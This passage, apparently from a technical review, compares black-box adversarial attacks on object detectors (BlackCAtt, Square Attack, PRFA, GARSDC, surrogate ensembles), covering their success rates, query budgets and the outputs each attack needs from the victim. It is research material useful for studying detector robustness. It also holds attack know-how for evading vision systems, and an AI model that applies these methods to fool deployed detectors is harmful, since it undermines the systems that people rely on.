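Summing the objects' scores can hide progress on one of them. If a change lowers one object's score from 0.8 to 0.3 but raises another's from 0.2 to 0.8, the total rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The search then tries keeping only the part of the change that belongs to the first object.

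### An attack that needs only boxes and labels

The basic version of BlackCAtt, the attack in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), does not use scores. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that lets the detector report the object even when the rest of the image is masked. It then adds noise only to those pixels and looks for the least distortion that removes the detection, changes its label or adds a false detection. For YOLOv11, the set extended beyond the object's box in 62% of images.

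With a limit on visible distortion, two versions of this attack removed 28% and 33% of YOLOv11's detections. Noise over the whole image removed 0.3%, and noise around the edge of the box removed 10%. Both noise baselines are weak, but the results suggest that the location of the noise matters.

Another version also uses confidence scores. This table compares it with two older attacks on images with exactly one detection, at what appears to be a root mean square budget of four grey levels:

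| Goal | Square Attack | PRFA | BlackCAtt | Queries, Square Attack | Queries, BlackCAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 27.7% | 17.7% | 22.8% | 274 | 261 |
| Change its label | 5.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 840 | 702 |
| Add a false detection | 79.2% | 55.6% | 68.3% | 107 | 42 |

Square Attack has a higher success rate than BlackCAtt for every goal, but BlackCAtt changes fewer pixels. Restricting Square Attack to the causal pixels cut the share of values it changed from 98.7% to 7.2%, while its success at removing detections fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%.

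The query counts leave out the roughly 2,125 calls per image needed to find the causal pixels, although the same pixels serve all three goals. The counts also seem to cover only successful attacks. If Square Attack's average included the 94.6% of attempted label changes that failed, and each had used the full 3,500 iterations, it would be above 3,300, not 840. The counts therefore aren't comparable with the averages from the PRFA experiments, which appear to include failures.

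### What each objective requires the attacker to see

| Objective | What the victim must return for each query |
|---|---|
| Balanced sum of surrogate losses | nothing |
| Search over ensemble weights | its loss on the target, or a substitute score |
| PRFA | final boxes, labels and confidences, plus another class's score |
| GARSDC | final boxes with scores for several classes |
| Highest matching confidence per object | final boxes, labels and confidences |
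| BlackCAtt, basic version | final boxes and labels |

PRFA's entry doesn't match its own description, in which the attacker sees only the top score for each box. The printed formula subtracts another class's score, so this attacker would have to drop that term. Several of these objectives also need reference boxes, which an attacker without the ground truth could get from one extra query on the clean image.

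Cai and colleagues compare the two approaches on ATSS, whose clean mAP is 0.54. PRFA reduced the mAP to 0.20 after about 3,500 queries and GARSDC reduced it to 0.04 after 1,837, while their five-surrogate vanishing attack reduced it to 0.00 after 10. The ensemble can use so few queries only if the attacker has five other detectors similar enough to the victim for perturbations computed on them to transfer.
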